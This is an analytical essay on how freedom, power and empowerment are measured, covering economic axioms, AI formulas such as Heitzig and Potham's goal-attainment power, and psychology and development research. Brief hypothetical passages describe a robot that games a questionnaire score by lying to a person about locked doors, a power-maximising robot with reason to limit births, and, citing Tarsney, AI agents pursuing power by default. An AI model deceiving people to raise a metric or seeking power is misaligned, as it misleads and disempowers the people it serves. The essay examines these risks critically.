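Economists usually account for quality by ranking each set according to its best option. This ranks walking above hopping, but it ignores every option except the favourite. If B prefers the library, locking the other three doors does not change the ranking of B's set. Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu therefore considered several ways to combine quality and quantity in 1993. One method compares the best options first and uses the count to break ties, another does the reverse, and a third ranks one set above another only if it does at least as well on both. The third method leaves many pairs unranked, such as a set of one excellent room and a set of three dull ones.

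Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had taken a different approach in 1982. They called an option significant if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else in the set. The principles that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one doesn't both seem natural, but together they conflict with the axiom that all single options offer equal freedom. The conflict arises whenever every reasonable person prefers one option to another. If they all prefer walking to hopping, then adding walking to hopping increases freedom, while adding hopping to walking leaves it unchanged. The set containing both therefore offers more freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone, so walking offers more freedom than hopping, although under the axiom they should tie.

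Pattanaik and Xu later counted only the options that at least one reasonable person would choose from the set. By this count, being able only to hop still ties with being able only to walk, since a person with one option will choose it. When comparing two sets, their refined version also leaves out any option that every reasonable person would reject in favour of something in the other set, which ranks walking above hopping. The difficulty is now deciding who is reasonable. Barberà and colleagues note that Jones and Sugden take the range of reasonable preferences as given.

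In 1995, Kenneth Arrow proposed assigning probabilities to the preferences a person might later have and averaging the value of the best option across them. Turner and colleagues use the same calculation for average optimal value, though they reached it by different reasoning. According to Foster, Arrow's measure can reduce to counting options when every possible order of preference is equally likely. The same happens in the hall, where having more doors always gives a higher score if rewards are independent and uniform. Average optimal value therefore answers Sen's objection only if the modeller assumes that people will usually prefer some rooms to others.

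A measure of choice also has to account for variety, because four nearly identical cells offer less choice than a library, a kitchen, a workshop and a garden. Several economists have proposed ranking sets by how dissimilar their options are or how wide a range they cover. These rankings require a definition of similarity, which can depend on the person choosing. Two rooms that are identical except that one has a step at the door are alike to C but very different to B.

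None of these methods takes account of why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues imagine a man who cannot become a football player. He has arguably lost more freedom if the cause is a state ban on Black players than if it is a physical disability, but the set of careers open to him is the same in both cases.

### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham designed their measure for an AI system, which they call a robot, whose task would be to preserve and increase people's power. They cite the capability approach as an inspiration. A goal, g, is any set of states in which a person might want the world to be. The person's capability to attain it from state s is

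C(s, g) = 1 if s is already in g

C(s, g) = γ × E[ C(s′, g) ] if it is not

and 0 if everything has ended without the goal being attained. E is the average over possible next states s′, given how the person would act with g as their goal and how the robot and everyone else are expected to act. To evaluate a state, the modeller works backwards from the possible endings. Apart from the discount γ, which is below 1, C is the probability of attaining the goal.

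The person's power is then

I(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of C(s, g)^ζ

where the exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms, several of which resemble those of Pattanaik and Xu. Neutrality requires that power depend only on how many goals the person can attain to what degree, whichever goals they are. Raising any C must raise power. The comparison between two situations must not depend on goals that are equally attainable in both, and adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. Together these conditions make power an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. In his 2010 paper, Foster had conjectured that a sum of this kind would be the right extension of counting to options that are only partly available.

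The other three axioms determine the shape. Shifting some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so that two certain outcomes are worth more than two coin tosses, which makes ζ greater than 1. Delaying everything equally must not change how situations compare, which leads to a power law. Finally, a person's power in two unconnected situations must add up, which leads to the logarithm. The axioms for C allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

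Suppose B can attain each of four goals with certainty. If we ignore discounting and any goals B has already attained, the sum is 4 and B has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whatever ζ is. If a disability then halves B's chance of attaining each goal, the sum with ζ = 1 is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which gives 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits, the same as if B could attain only one goal, with certainty. The table makes the same simplifications and treats each room as a goal.

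| Hall | Information-theoretic empowerment | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 1 | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working doors | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two working doors | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four doors that lead to a random room 40% of the time | 0.64 bits | 1.49 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Four doors that each stay stuck half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Four doors to random rooms | 0 bits | 0 bits | −2 bits |

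Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2, and their main argument concerns the last row. If B controls which of k outcomes happens, B has log₂ k bits. If the same outcome happens whatever B does, B has 0 bits, and they suggest that neither B nor "nature" has any power. If chance alone picks the outcome, they argue, nature has all the power that B had in the first case, so B's score should be −log₂ k. The formula gives (1 − ζ) × log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only if ζ is 2.

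This argument is more about making the scale symmetrical than about people. It also works only if being in the hall, where B already is, does not count as a goal. Elsewhere, Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some goal, so that power is never negative. If they included the hall, B would have 2.32 bits with control over everything and 1 bit with one fixed outcome. Symmetry would then require a score of −0.32 bits for the random hall, which no value of ζ can produce. The disability example may be a better test of ζ, since it directly concerns how much a halved chance is worth.

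Their third proposition relates the measure to information-theoretic empowerment. If each outcome is a goal and the person always takes the best action, then I with ζ = 1 is at least as high as information-theoretic empowerment. For any ζ of 1 or more, it is at least

the maximum, over B's patterns of choice, of [ I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) × H(S′|A) ]

where I(A; S′) is the mutual information between action and outcome, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. In the faulty hall with ζ = 2, this limit is 0.64 − 1.36, or about −0.71 bits, well below the actual 0.97. With reliable doors there is no remaining uncertainty, and both measures equal the logarithm of the count. Sen's objection therefore applies to goal-attainment power as well.

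### People as they are

The two measures give different values when people make mistakes. The confused B who walks through a random door 40% of the time still has the full 2 bits of information-theoretic empowerment, but B's goal-attainment power with ζ = 2 is 0.97 bits, the same as in the faulty hall.

The model of how B behaves thus serves as the conversion factors. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes one version in detail. With some probability, a person acts from habit, which also reflects social norms. Otherwise the person chooses imperfectly, taking better actions more often than worse ones. The person's beliefs about what others will do may also be wrong. Physical limits affect which actions are available and what results they have, so the steps to the library lower B's score in the same way as a stiff door.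 Other people's expected behaviour covers much of what London and Heidari classify as social conditions.

When a measure of power accounts for B's mistakes, adding options can lower B's power, which cannot happen if options are simply counted. Suppose B is nine times as likely to take the door B wants as any other given door. With ζ = 2, one door is worth 0 bits, four doors 1.17 bits, and eight doors 1.34 bits, which is the maximum. Sixteen doors are worth 1.17 bits again, and sixty-four are worth 0. A robot that maximised information-theoretic empowerment would keep adding doors, whereas a robot that maximised this measure would stop at about eight.

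The robot could also raise B's score by giving B a key, teaching B to find the way or building a ramp, and it would compare these only by their effect on power. London and Heidari think that choosing whether to change a person's resources, the person or society is always an ethical question. Someone who cannot climb steps might reasonably object to a robot that favoured surgery over a ramp because surgery would give them slightly more options.

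### Whether all goals should count alike

The goals in Heitzig and Potham's measure can concern anything in the world, including whether a stranger gets out of the boiler room, so the measure is closer to what Sen calls agency than to what he calls well-being. But because of its neutrality axiom, the measure gives hopping home the same weight as walking, whereas Sen counts what people have reason to value.

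Heitzig and Potham defend this choice by appealing to what a robot can reliably know. People's actual goals change, and observers cannot always identify them from behaviour. An approach based on values would require the robot to understand what things mean to people, and a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. Their working hypothesis is that a robot could be safe and useful without forming any beliefs about what a particular person wants.

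This gives a reason to use neutrality in a machine, but it doesn't show that all goals matter equally. Choosing the set of goals also requires judgements about value. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the set from the generic human goals that language models have learned, which presumably seldom include hopping. They acknowledge that the set can distort the results if it divides some goals into many more variants than others. They suggest making every possible state a goal instead, but then the measure depends on how finely the modeller describes the world, as the count did when the red room was divided into a hundred floor tiles. They also mention a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals are likely and weights them accordingly. That would make it more like an ordinary assistant, with the same risk of guessing people's goals wrongly.

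London and Heidari build value judgements into their model from the start. They first identify the part of the capability set in which a person is above the threshold for every basic capability, using Nussbaum's list as an example. They then add the person's life plan, a considered and well-informed view of a good life. Under this plan, the person rates each combination of functionings on several scales, such as work and family, without assuming that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Some combinations will be "maximal", meaning that no available alternative is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one.

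An AI system may interact with someone only if the person can still live above all the thresholds and, for every maximal life that was available before, a life at least as good is still available. Further conditions separate trivial from meaningful benefits. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone adds an option, but this hardly matters to most people. A system that helps an older person with failing memory plan meals and shopping may preserve their independence.

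Suppose a company adds ten storerooms to the hall and closes the library. The number of rooms rises from 4 to 13, and B's goal-attainment power rises from 2 to 3.70 bits. If B's life plan centres on reading, the change violates London and Heidari's second condition. If the company instead keeps the library and locks every other room, B's power falls to 0 bits, yet both conditions hold, provided that a life around the library keeps B above the thresholds. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so London and Heidari could still object on other grounds, such as domination. They also treat B's values as fixed and leave changing values for later work. If the company first persuaded B to care only about the library and then locked the other rooms, this would be harder to detect with their conditions than with a measure that covers many goals.

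London and Heidari want to give ethicists and engineers a shared vocabulary, and they say they do not currently intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria. Heitzig and Potham, by contrast, need a number that a robot can calculate.

### Combining the power of many people

Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores with the formula

P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × I)

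where I is each person's power and ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. The main axioms behind it are that everyone counts equally, that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. If one has 2 bits and the other 0, P is about −0.32, although the total number of bits is the same. However much power the first person gained after that, P would never get back to 0.

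This bears on Sen's objection, in his 1979 lecture, that utilitarians, who maximise total welfare, would give less income to a disabled person who got less benefit from each unit of it. Suppose there are six units of money, and that C converts each into 1 bit of power but B converts each into only half a bit. Maximising the total number of bits would give all six units to C. With ξ = 1, P is highest if B receives about 3.3 units and C about 2.7. B then has about 1.67 bits and C about 2.67, so the extra money only partly compensates B.

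Similar formulas combine P over time and across uncertain futures. They discourage the robot from reducing people's power now to give them more later, and from risking their power for a chance of more. The robot would favour high-scoring actions but not always take the highest-scoring one, partly because Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power.

P also falls as the number of people grows. One person with 1 bit of power gives P = 1, and two such people give P = 0. Heitzig and Potham suggest reading a negative P as a total amount of disempowerment, to which each additional person with limited power adds. Their model takes the population as given, and they expect difficulties over population ethics in larger applications. A robot that could influence how many people are born would have a reason to keep the number down, even if everyone born would have as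 much power as people have now.

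## What empowerment means in psychology and development studies

Heitzig and Potham call what their robot does for people "empowerment". Social workers, psychologists and development researchers had used the word for decades before AI researchers did, usually to mean that people who lacked power gained control over their lives, and often also that they came to feel in control.

### One word with two histories

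In *Black Empowerment* (1976), the American social work scholar Barbara Solomon used "empowerment" to mean work with clients that reduces the powerlessness caused by belonging to a stigmatised group. Julian Rappaport then made it a central idea of community psychology, which studies people in their social settings. In a 1980 address, he told his colleagues to pay attention to the conflict between seeing people in trouble as having needs and seeing them as having rights. His *Terms of Empowerment/Exemplars of Prevention* (1987) described empowerment as a process by which people, organisations and communities "gain mastery over their affairs". He meant the term to cover a sense of personal control as well as actual influence, political power and legal rights.

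The idea spread quickly. Perkins and Zimmerman (1995), in *Empowerment Theory, Research, and Application*, searched a psychology database for "empower" in titles and abstracts and found 96 articles from 1974 to 1986 and 686 from 1987 to 1993. They complained that many writers used the word loosely. In development work, feminist activists, many of them in South Asia, adopted the word in the 1980s for collective challenges to men's power over women. By 2000 empowerment was official policy, and the third of the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals was to promote gender equality and empower women.

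The term "empowerment" in AI research seems to have a separate origin. Klyubin and colleagues named the social sciences among their inspirations in their 2005 conference paper and in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, but neither paper cites work on empowerment from social work, psychology or development studies. They mostly cite work on information theory, cybernetics and James Gibson's theory of perception. The companion paper mentions that people and states strive for money, power and control, but only as one example of a pattern that also includes predators and board game players.

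### Measuring the sense of control

Marc Zimmerman divides psychological empowerment into three components. The intrapersonal component is a person's sense of control, the interactional component is a critical understanding of the social and political environment, and the behavioural component is taking part in the community. A tenant might believe she can influence her landlord, know which official enforces the housing rules, and go to tenants' meetings. *Defining psychological empowerment construct* (Miguel, Ornelas and Maroco, 2015) adapts this approach for Portugal, using a separate scale for each component.

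Zimmerman doubts that a single universal measure of empowerment is possible, because empowerment takes different forms in different settings and populations. But Klyubin and colleagues wanted one formula that would work for any agent in any environment.

Gretchen Spreitzer's questionnaire covers only the workplace. Employees rate how much they agree with twelve statements, three for each of four dimensions. The statements in the table are paraphrases.

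| Dimension | What it covers | Typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Fit between the job and the person's values | My work matters to me |
| Competence | Belief in one's ability to do the job | I can do this job well |
| Self-determination | Choice over how to do the work | I decide how to go about my work |
| Impact | Influence over results at work | I affect what happens in my department |

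Spreitzer (1995), in *Psychological Empowerment in the Workplace*, tested the scale on employees of an industrial company and an insurance company. The answers fell into the four expected groups, and each group contributed to an overall score. The score's internal consistency was 0.72 in the industrial company and 0.62 in the insurance company; researchers often want at least 0.7. *Psychological empowerment as a multidimensional construct*, a later test with 160 nurses, also supported the four dimensions, but unlike in Spreitzer's results, self-determination appeared to come before impact. The same pattern appeared a year later, after the nurses' employer had redesigned their jobs.

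Tests of this kind show that the questionnaire measures four distinct beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. An employee who wrongly thinks her department follows her advice gets the same impact score as one who is right.

### Measuring who decides

Development researchers have focused more on decisions. Kabeer (1999), in *Resources, Agency, Achievements*, defines women's empowerment as the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices gain it. Strategic choices include whether to marry and how to earn a living. Kabeer divides the ability to choose into resources, agency and achievements. For example, a title to land is a resource, deciding what to plant on it is agency, and a better-fed family is an achievement.

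On this definition, someone who has always had plenty of choices may be powerful but has not been empowered. The formal measure, in bits, describes a person's position at one moment, so the closest equivalent to empowerment would be a rise from a low score. That rise still wouldn't show how much the new choices matter, because a choice between two husbands and a choice between two hats would each count as 1 bit.

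Resources are the easiest of the three to count, but Kabeer warns against measuring only them. BroadAgenda reported her as saying that paid work may be one pathway to empowerment but is not the same thing, and that a higher standard of living need not challenge anybody's power. Richardson (2018), in *Measuring Women's Empowerment*, accordingly treats resources as an indirect measure of empowerment, because they are only favourable conditions for it.

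The best-known attempt to put such ideas into a survey is the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which the International Food Policy Research Institute, the US Agency for International Development and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative launched in 2012. Interviewers question a woman and a man in the same household separately. Each person is either adequate or inadequate on ten indicators, which belong to five equally weighted domains:

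| Domain | Indicators | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Input into farming decisions; autonomy | 1/10 |
| Resources | Owning assets; buying, selling or transferring them; access to and decisions about credit | 1/15 |
| Income | Control over how to use income | 1/5 |
| Leadership | Membership of a group; speaking in public | 1/10 |
| Time | Workload; leisure | 1/10 |

A woman counts as empowered if the weights of the indicators on which she is adequate add up to at least 80%. A woman who is inadequate only on the three resource indicators scores 80% and counts as empowered, while one who lacks only control over income and enough leisure scores 70% and does not.

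The first part of the index, which makes up 90% of the total, counts each empowered woman as 1 and every other woman as the weighted share of indicators in which she is adequate. If 40% of the women in a region are empowered and the other 60% are adequate, on average, in 65% of the weighted indicators, this part equals 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.79. The other 10% of the index reflects how far women fall behind the men in their own households.

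The index mostly measures assets and decisions, but it also measures feelings. The leisure indicator is based on whether a woman is satisfied with her free time, and the public speaking indicator on whether she is comfortable speaking in public. A woman who, like Elster's fox, has stopped expecting any leisure could therefore pass the leisure indicator. A shorter version uses only six indicators, partly because respondents had trouble understanding the autonomy questions.

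### More livestock and less say

A randomised trial in Bangladesh shows why it matters which of these things researchers measure. The development organisation BRAC gave livestock and training to women in extremely poor households. Roy, Ara, Das and Quisumbing (2015), in *"Flypaper Effects" in Transfers Targeted to Women*, found that the households became richer and the women kept ownership of the animals, but men owned most of the new assets the households later acquired. The women also had less control over income than women in the comparison group and left home less, which fits with having animals to tend there. Yet they reported intangible gains, such as better social connections, and some preferred working at home, given local attitudes to women who worked outside the home. Researchers who counted only livestock, or asked only how the women felt, would have missed their loss of control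 over income.

*The Miracle of Microfinance?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in Hyderabad. Access to small loans led households to invest more in their businesses but did not significantly change women's say in household decisions.

Formal measures can represent this pattern if the modeller scores each member of the household separately. Suppose a wife can choose among four doors, which gives her 2 bits of information-theoretic empowerment. The household then gets four more doors, but her husband makes the choice half the time, picking each of the eight equally often regardless of what she wants. A modeller who treats the household as one agent would report a rise from 2 bits to 3. But the wife now gets the door she chooses with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/8 ≈ 0.56, and her own score falls from 2 bits to about 0.78.

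### Whether feeling in control is enough

In *What's Wrong with Empowerment* (1993), the psychologist Stephanie Riger objected that researchers often measured people's sense of control when they should have measured control over resources and policy. A programme can then count as a success even if the same people still make the decisions. Spreitzer, in a later overview, accepts that some employees still feel powerless after managers share information and authority with them, while others feel and act empowered without any of the usual conditions. She also describes managers who announce that their staff are empowered but react badly when someone makes a decision alone, because they wanted only suggestions.

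Defenders of the psychological approach reply that people rarely use power they don't believe they have. Spreitzer, DeJanasz and Quinn (1997), in *Empowered to Lead*, compared how empowered 393 supervisors at a large company felt with how their subordinates described them. Subordinates saw the supervisors who felt more empowered as more innovative, more inspiring and more influential with their own bosses. How empowered supervisors felt was unrelated to how closely they monitored people. This is stronger evidence than a single questionnaire because the supervisors didn't rate their own behavior, although they did choose which subordinates to ask. The direction of causation is unclear, since having a boss who listens could also make a supervisor feel empowered.

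A randomised trial in Kolkata avoids that problem. *Sex Workers, Self-Image, and Stigma* (Ghosal, Jana and colleagues, 2022) tested a psychological programme that gave sex workers no money and no new rights. The programme improved their self-image and their choices about saving and preventive health care, with effects that lasted more than a year. Self-image is broader than a sense of control, but the result supports the general claim that changing how people see themselves can change what they do.

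Acting on a sense of control does not necessarily increase a person's power. Perkins and Zimmerman give the example of a teenager who tries to gain some control over his neighbourhood by confronting a gang. They also point out that organising a community in an oppressive society may bring harsher repression. In such cases the feeling affects action, as the defenders say, but the person may end up with less control than before.

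### Unlocked doors that B believes are locked

Suppose all four doors in the hall are unlocked but B believes they are locked. Half the time B tries the door to the room B wants, and otherwise B waits in the hall. The table compares this B with one who knows the truth and one who believes locked doors are unlocked. Only the four rooms count as outcomes and goals, and the values for goal-attainment power use ζ = 2 and no discounting.

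| Situation | Information-theoretic empowerment | B's own estimate of it | Score on a questionnaire about control | Goal-attainment power, with B's belief in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four unlocked doors, and B knows it | 2 bits | 2 bits | High | 2 bits |
| Four unlocked doors, but B thinks all are locked | 2 bits | 0 bits | Low | 0 bits |
| One unlocked door, but B thinks all four are unlocked | 0 bits | 2 bits | High | 0 bits |

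The third column follows Salge and colleagues in distinguishing an agent's actual empowerment, which here is a fact about the hall, from the value the agent would calculate from its own, possibly faulty, model of the world. Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment the "perceived" amount of control, by which they mean that the agent can sense the results of its actions. In one of their simulations, an agent moves around a grid that contains a box it can push. Its five-step empowerment is about 5.93 bits far from the box and up to 7.79 bits near it, but if the agent can't sense the box, it is 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent's beliefs about its ability to push things don't affect these values. Similarly, B would notice at once if a door opened, so B keeps the full 2 bits even if B never tries one.

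People's sense of control may stay close to their actual control when they get quick feedback. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task were frustrated when their information-theoretic empowerment was low and performed better when it was high. They constantly saw what their actions did, whereas B's mistake can last because B seldom tests it.

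Goal-attainment power falls from 2 bits to 0 in the second row, as it did when the doors stayed stuck half the time. But the score stays at 2 bits if the modeller leaves out B's mistaken belief and assumes that B always tries the right door.

A robot that used the fuller model would have a reason to tell B that the doors are unlocked. Heitzig and Potham similarly argue that their robot would make binding promises about how it will respond to people, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. A robot that maximised information-theoretic empowerment would have no reason to do so, since that measure does not depend on what people believe. A robot that maximised B's questionnaire score could leave three doors locked and tell B that all four were unlocked.

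### Which kind of empowerment AI would bring

People who claim that AI will be empowering use the word in all of these senses. In a July 2025 open letter, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that superintelligence could begin "a new era of personal empowerment" in which people have greater agency to improve the world as they choose. In Kabeer's terms, the assistant Meta wants to give everyone is a resource, and the claim about greater agency is a prediction about what people will do with it. The letter doesn't include a way to measure either the resource or the agency.

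Heitzig and Potham's 2026 proposal is more exact and more limited. They define empowering people as raising their goal-attainment power, and say that they are not trying to capture every aspect of the existing notions. A person's feelings count only to the extent that they affect what the person does. The assistants that Yang and colleagues trained in grid worlds raised empowerment in the information-theoretic sense. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues warn of is a loss of actual influence, which is the political half of Rappaport's definition.

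Zuckerberg and Kulveit and colleagues could both be right, because an assistant could make its users more confident and capable while they lost influence over their employers and governments. Researchers could test whether this happens by copying the trial in Bangladesh. They would give the assistant to some people and not to others, then ask both groups who makes the decisions that affect them, as well as what they can now do and how they feel about it.

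## Whether power has one correct definition

Some disputes about empowerment arise only because people use the word for different things. If every dispute about power were like this, people could end them by using a different word for each thing. But the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people will always disagree about the proper use of certain concepts, with respectable arguments on each side and none that settles the matter.

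Gallie imagined a sport like skittles with no scores and no judges. One team specialises in fast bowling, another in accuracy, another in spin. The "champions" are whoever plays best, so each team's supporters call their own side the true champions and try to win over the undecided. The supporters are not just using one word for several things, because nobody can bowl with speed alone, and all the teams believe they are playing the same game well. Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

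1. It credits somebody with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All sides trace their use back to an original example whose authority they accept.
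7. Competition between them plausibly sustains or develops the achievement better than anything else would.

He added the last two because the first five also fit a word whose users are merely confusing two ideas. Democracy was one of his examples. Some people think it mainly means that citizens can remove a government, others that anyone can rise to office, and others that citizens take part continuously. All three groups can claim that their view comes from a long tradition of revolts against inequality.

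### Whether power is such a concept

Lukes claimed in 1974 that power is essentially contested. His definition then referred to the interests of B, the person subject to power, so applying it requires a view of what those interests are. A liberal looks at what B openly pursues in politics, a reformist adds the wants that the political system deflects or hides, and a radical asks what B would want if able to choose. Lukes defended the radical view, which he called "ineradicably evaluative". He could consistently think this view the best while calling power essentially contested, since in Gallie's example of such a concept, each team's supporters think their own team is the best.

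Power fits some of Gallie's conditions better than others. Scholars rank its parts differently. Dahl emphasises decisions, for example, while Pettit emphasises the power to interfere. But calling a kidnapper powerful does not credit them with a valued achievement. An original example that everyone accepts is also hard to find, since Hobbes alone gave two definitions within eleven years.

Macdonald (1976), in *Is ‘Power’ Essentially Contested?*, made a different objection. According to Clarke (1979), in *Eccentrically Contested Concepts*, Macdonald distinguished disputes within a concept from disputes that arise from the values behind people's use of it, and placed disputes about power in the second group. Suppose two people agree that A talked B out of wanting to go to the library, and agree about what B would otherwise have done, but only one thinks this was bad for B. Macdonald could say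 they disagree about what is good for B, not about power. Lukes (1977), in *A Reply to K. I. Macdonald*, answered that Macdonald had not shown what the mistake was or why it did any harm.

The political philosopher Felix Oppenheim tried to separate the two questions completely. In *Political Concepts: A Reconstruction* (1981), he proposed defining political terms in purely descriptive language, so that people with opposed values could agree on who has power before arguing about who should have it. Under such a definition, an official and an extortionist who are equally able to make B leave by the red door would have equal power over that choice, as they do under Dahl's M.

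Lukes and Haglund deny that any conception of power is neutral, partly because narrow definitions close off questions. They criticise the assumptions that power must be intentional, must involve a positive act, must satisfy its holder's wants and must work by changing other people's incentives. The United States showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. By contrast, the greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel acts out of weakness when he displays a communist slogan in his shop to avoid trouble. These examples support a wider definition, but it could still be descriptive. M, for instance, requires no intention, and the act it measures can be a refusal.

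Their other reason is stronger. A has more power overall than B if A can bring about more significant outcomes, and people cannot judge significance without relying on their values. If A scores 2 bits for controlling two lamps, and also 2 bits for controlling one lamp and B's location, the modeller has treated moving a person as equal to switching on a light. But some comparisons don't require such a judgement. If A has both lamps and the lever that moves B, A can do everything that was possible with either pair of devices, so we can tell that A now has more power without weighing lamps against people.

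Mark Haugaard thinks Lukes was right to reject a single neutral definition but did not go far enough. He treats power as a "family resemblance" concept, an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that board games, ball games and card games overlap in various ways without all sharing one feature. The family would include power-to, power-over, domination, legitimate power and empowerment. Haugaard still requires people to show that a usage is a good tool for their purpose. Morriss had similarly distinguished practical, moral and evaluative purposes. A key that A will never use can be ignored when predicting whether B will reach the library, but not when judging whether B lives at A's mercy. The weakness of this view is that people can choose a purpose to suit the result they want. For example, a company could measure only B's chance of reaching the room B now wants, and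 so never detect that it had changed B's wants.

In 1957, Dahl predicted that researchers would produce many theories of limited scope, each with a definition of power suited to its own work, rather than a single theory of power.

### Five formal definitions

In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), Riker compared five formal definitions of power from the preceding decade. He imagined three people who have an equal chance to influence an outcome and no chance to influence one another.

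| Definition | What it measures | Result for the three people |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik | How often a voter would be the one who completes a majority | 1/3 each |
| James March | How far one person's choice narrows the possible outcomes, compared with another's | All equal |
| Robert Dahl | How much A's act changes the probability of B's response | 0 |
| Dorwin Cartwright | The strongest psychological force A can exert on B, minus B's resistance | 0 |
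| Georg Karlsson | The difference between the best and worst rewards A can give B | 0 |

Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of cause. The first resembles a recipe, in that heat causes iron to glow because people can make iron glow by heating it. A recipe takes all other conditions for granted, and there may be no recipe for a given effect. The second idea is that a cause is a full set of necessary and sufficient conditions, so every outcome has a cause, even if nobody has identified it. Riker thought Karlsson's definition most clearly reflected the first idea, and Shapley and Shubik's the second. Shapley and Shubik's shares add up to 1 so long as there is an outcome, whereas power over people can be 0 for everyone.

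His first impulse was to abandon the concept of power. He expected little sympathy for that, so he asked researchers to state which idea of causation they were using and recommended definitions based on outcomes.

His diagnosis explains only part of the disagreement, because the result also depends on what the power is over. If the three people are a committee voting by majority, and colleagues are equally likely to vote either way, each member's M is 0 over a colleague's vote but 0.5 over the committee's decision. Both calculations use the same formula and the same idea of cause. Karlsson's result also holds only if nobody's vote affects anyone else's reward, which would be false if the committee's members cared about the decision.

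The Shapley–Shubik index divides a fixed total of 1 among the people involved. At the heavy door that opens only if B and C both push, it gives each of them 1/2, which solves the problem of dividing the credit. If three people are available and any two would be enough, each gets 1/3, although none has any information-theoretic empowerment when all three push. But with a fixed total, nobody can gain power unless somebody else loses it, so the index can't represent Bales's example of a cancer cure that gives both the researcher and the patients more power-to.

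### A vote with unequal weights

Riker also worked through a vote in which three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. The members can join the motion's supporters one at a time in six possible orders, and for each order Shapley and Shubik give all the credit to the member who brings the total to at least 51. The members with 49 votes and 1 vote each do this in only one order, when they join second, right after the largest member. The largest member does it in the other four, so the shares of the credit are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

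Riker's alternative credits everyone who has joined by the time the total reaches 51. The largest member is credited in all six orders and each of the others in four, so their shares of the 14 credits are 6/14, 4/14 and 4/14.

He described these members as necessary, but some are not. If the members with 49 votes and 1 vote join before the largest, the winning group contains all three, yet it could lose either of the smaller members and still win. If we count only the members each group needs in order to win, the numbers are 6, 2 and 2, which give the same shares as the index that the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965. Dahl's M for each member's power over the result has the same proportions if the other two members are equally likely to vote either way.

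| Rule | Member with 50 votes | Member with 49 votes | Member with 1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Riker's alternative | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Only members the group cannot lose | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Dahl's M over the result | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four rules give the largest member the most power and the other two equal power, although one of those two has 49 times as many votes as the other. The rules differ in how much more power they give the largest member. Riker found that his formula gives the Shapley–Shubik result if the only position worth having is that of the member who completes the majority, perhaps because the last member to join can demand something in return. The gap between 2/3 and 3/7 therefore reflects both the voting rule and an assumption about what members gain from their position.

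### What the measures can agree on

Measures of power that disagree on amounts can still agree on order. They have good reason to agree when C can bring about everything that B can, since C is then at least as powerful as B. Oberman's ordering of achievable futures is based on this idea, where a future is the share of discounted time an agent spends in each state taking each action.

Oberman notes that C has all of B's futures exactly when C can do at least as well as B under every possible utility function. If C has all of B's futures, C can always copy B's best plan. If B has a future that C lacks, some utility function favours that future over everything C can achieve. When C has all of B's futures, every measure that respects the ordering ranks C at least as high as B, including the count of reachable states, average optimal value and information-theoretic empowerment.

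Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a similar idea to ask what can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown. Each plan open to the agent gives a lottery, meaning a probability for every final outcome. The agent's goals are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another, rules out no region of possible goals and almost never leaves the agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney defines four ways in which one set of lotteries can offer more power than another:

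| Relation | What it requires | Choice of an agent with unknown goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The larger set contains the smaller one and more | More likely to choose the larger set |
| Interiority | The smaller set lies inside the larger one without touching its edge | Almost certain to choose the larger set |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after swapping the labels of outcomes | At least as likely to choose the larger set |
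| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after swapping the labels | More likely to choose the larger set |

The faulty hall, whose doors work 60% of the time, illustrates interiority. B can only set a room's probability between 10% and 70%, whereas four working doors allow anything from 0 to 100%. Anyone who cares which room they end up in will prefer the working doors. Swapping labels allows a hall that leads to three rooms to be compared with a hall that leads to two other rooms.

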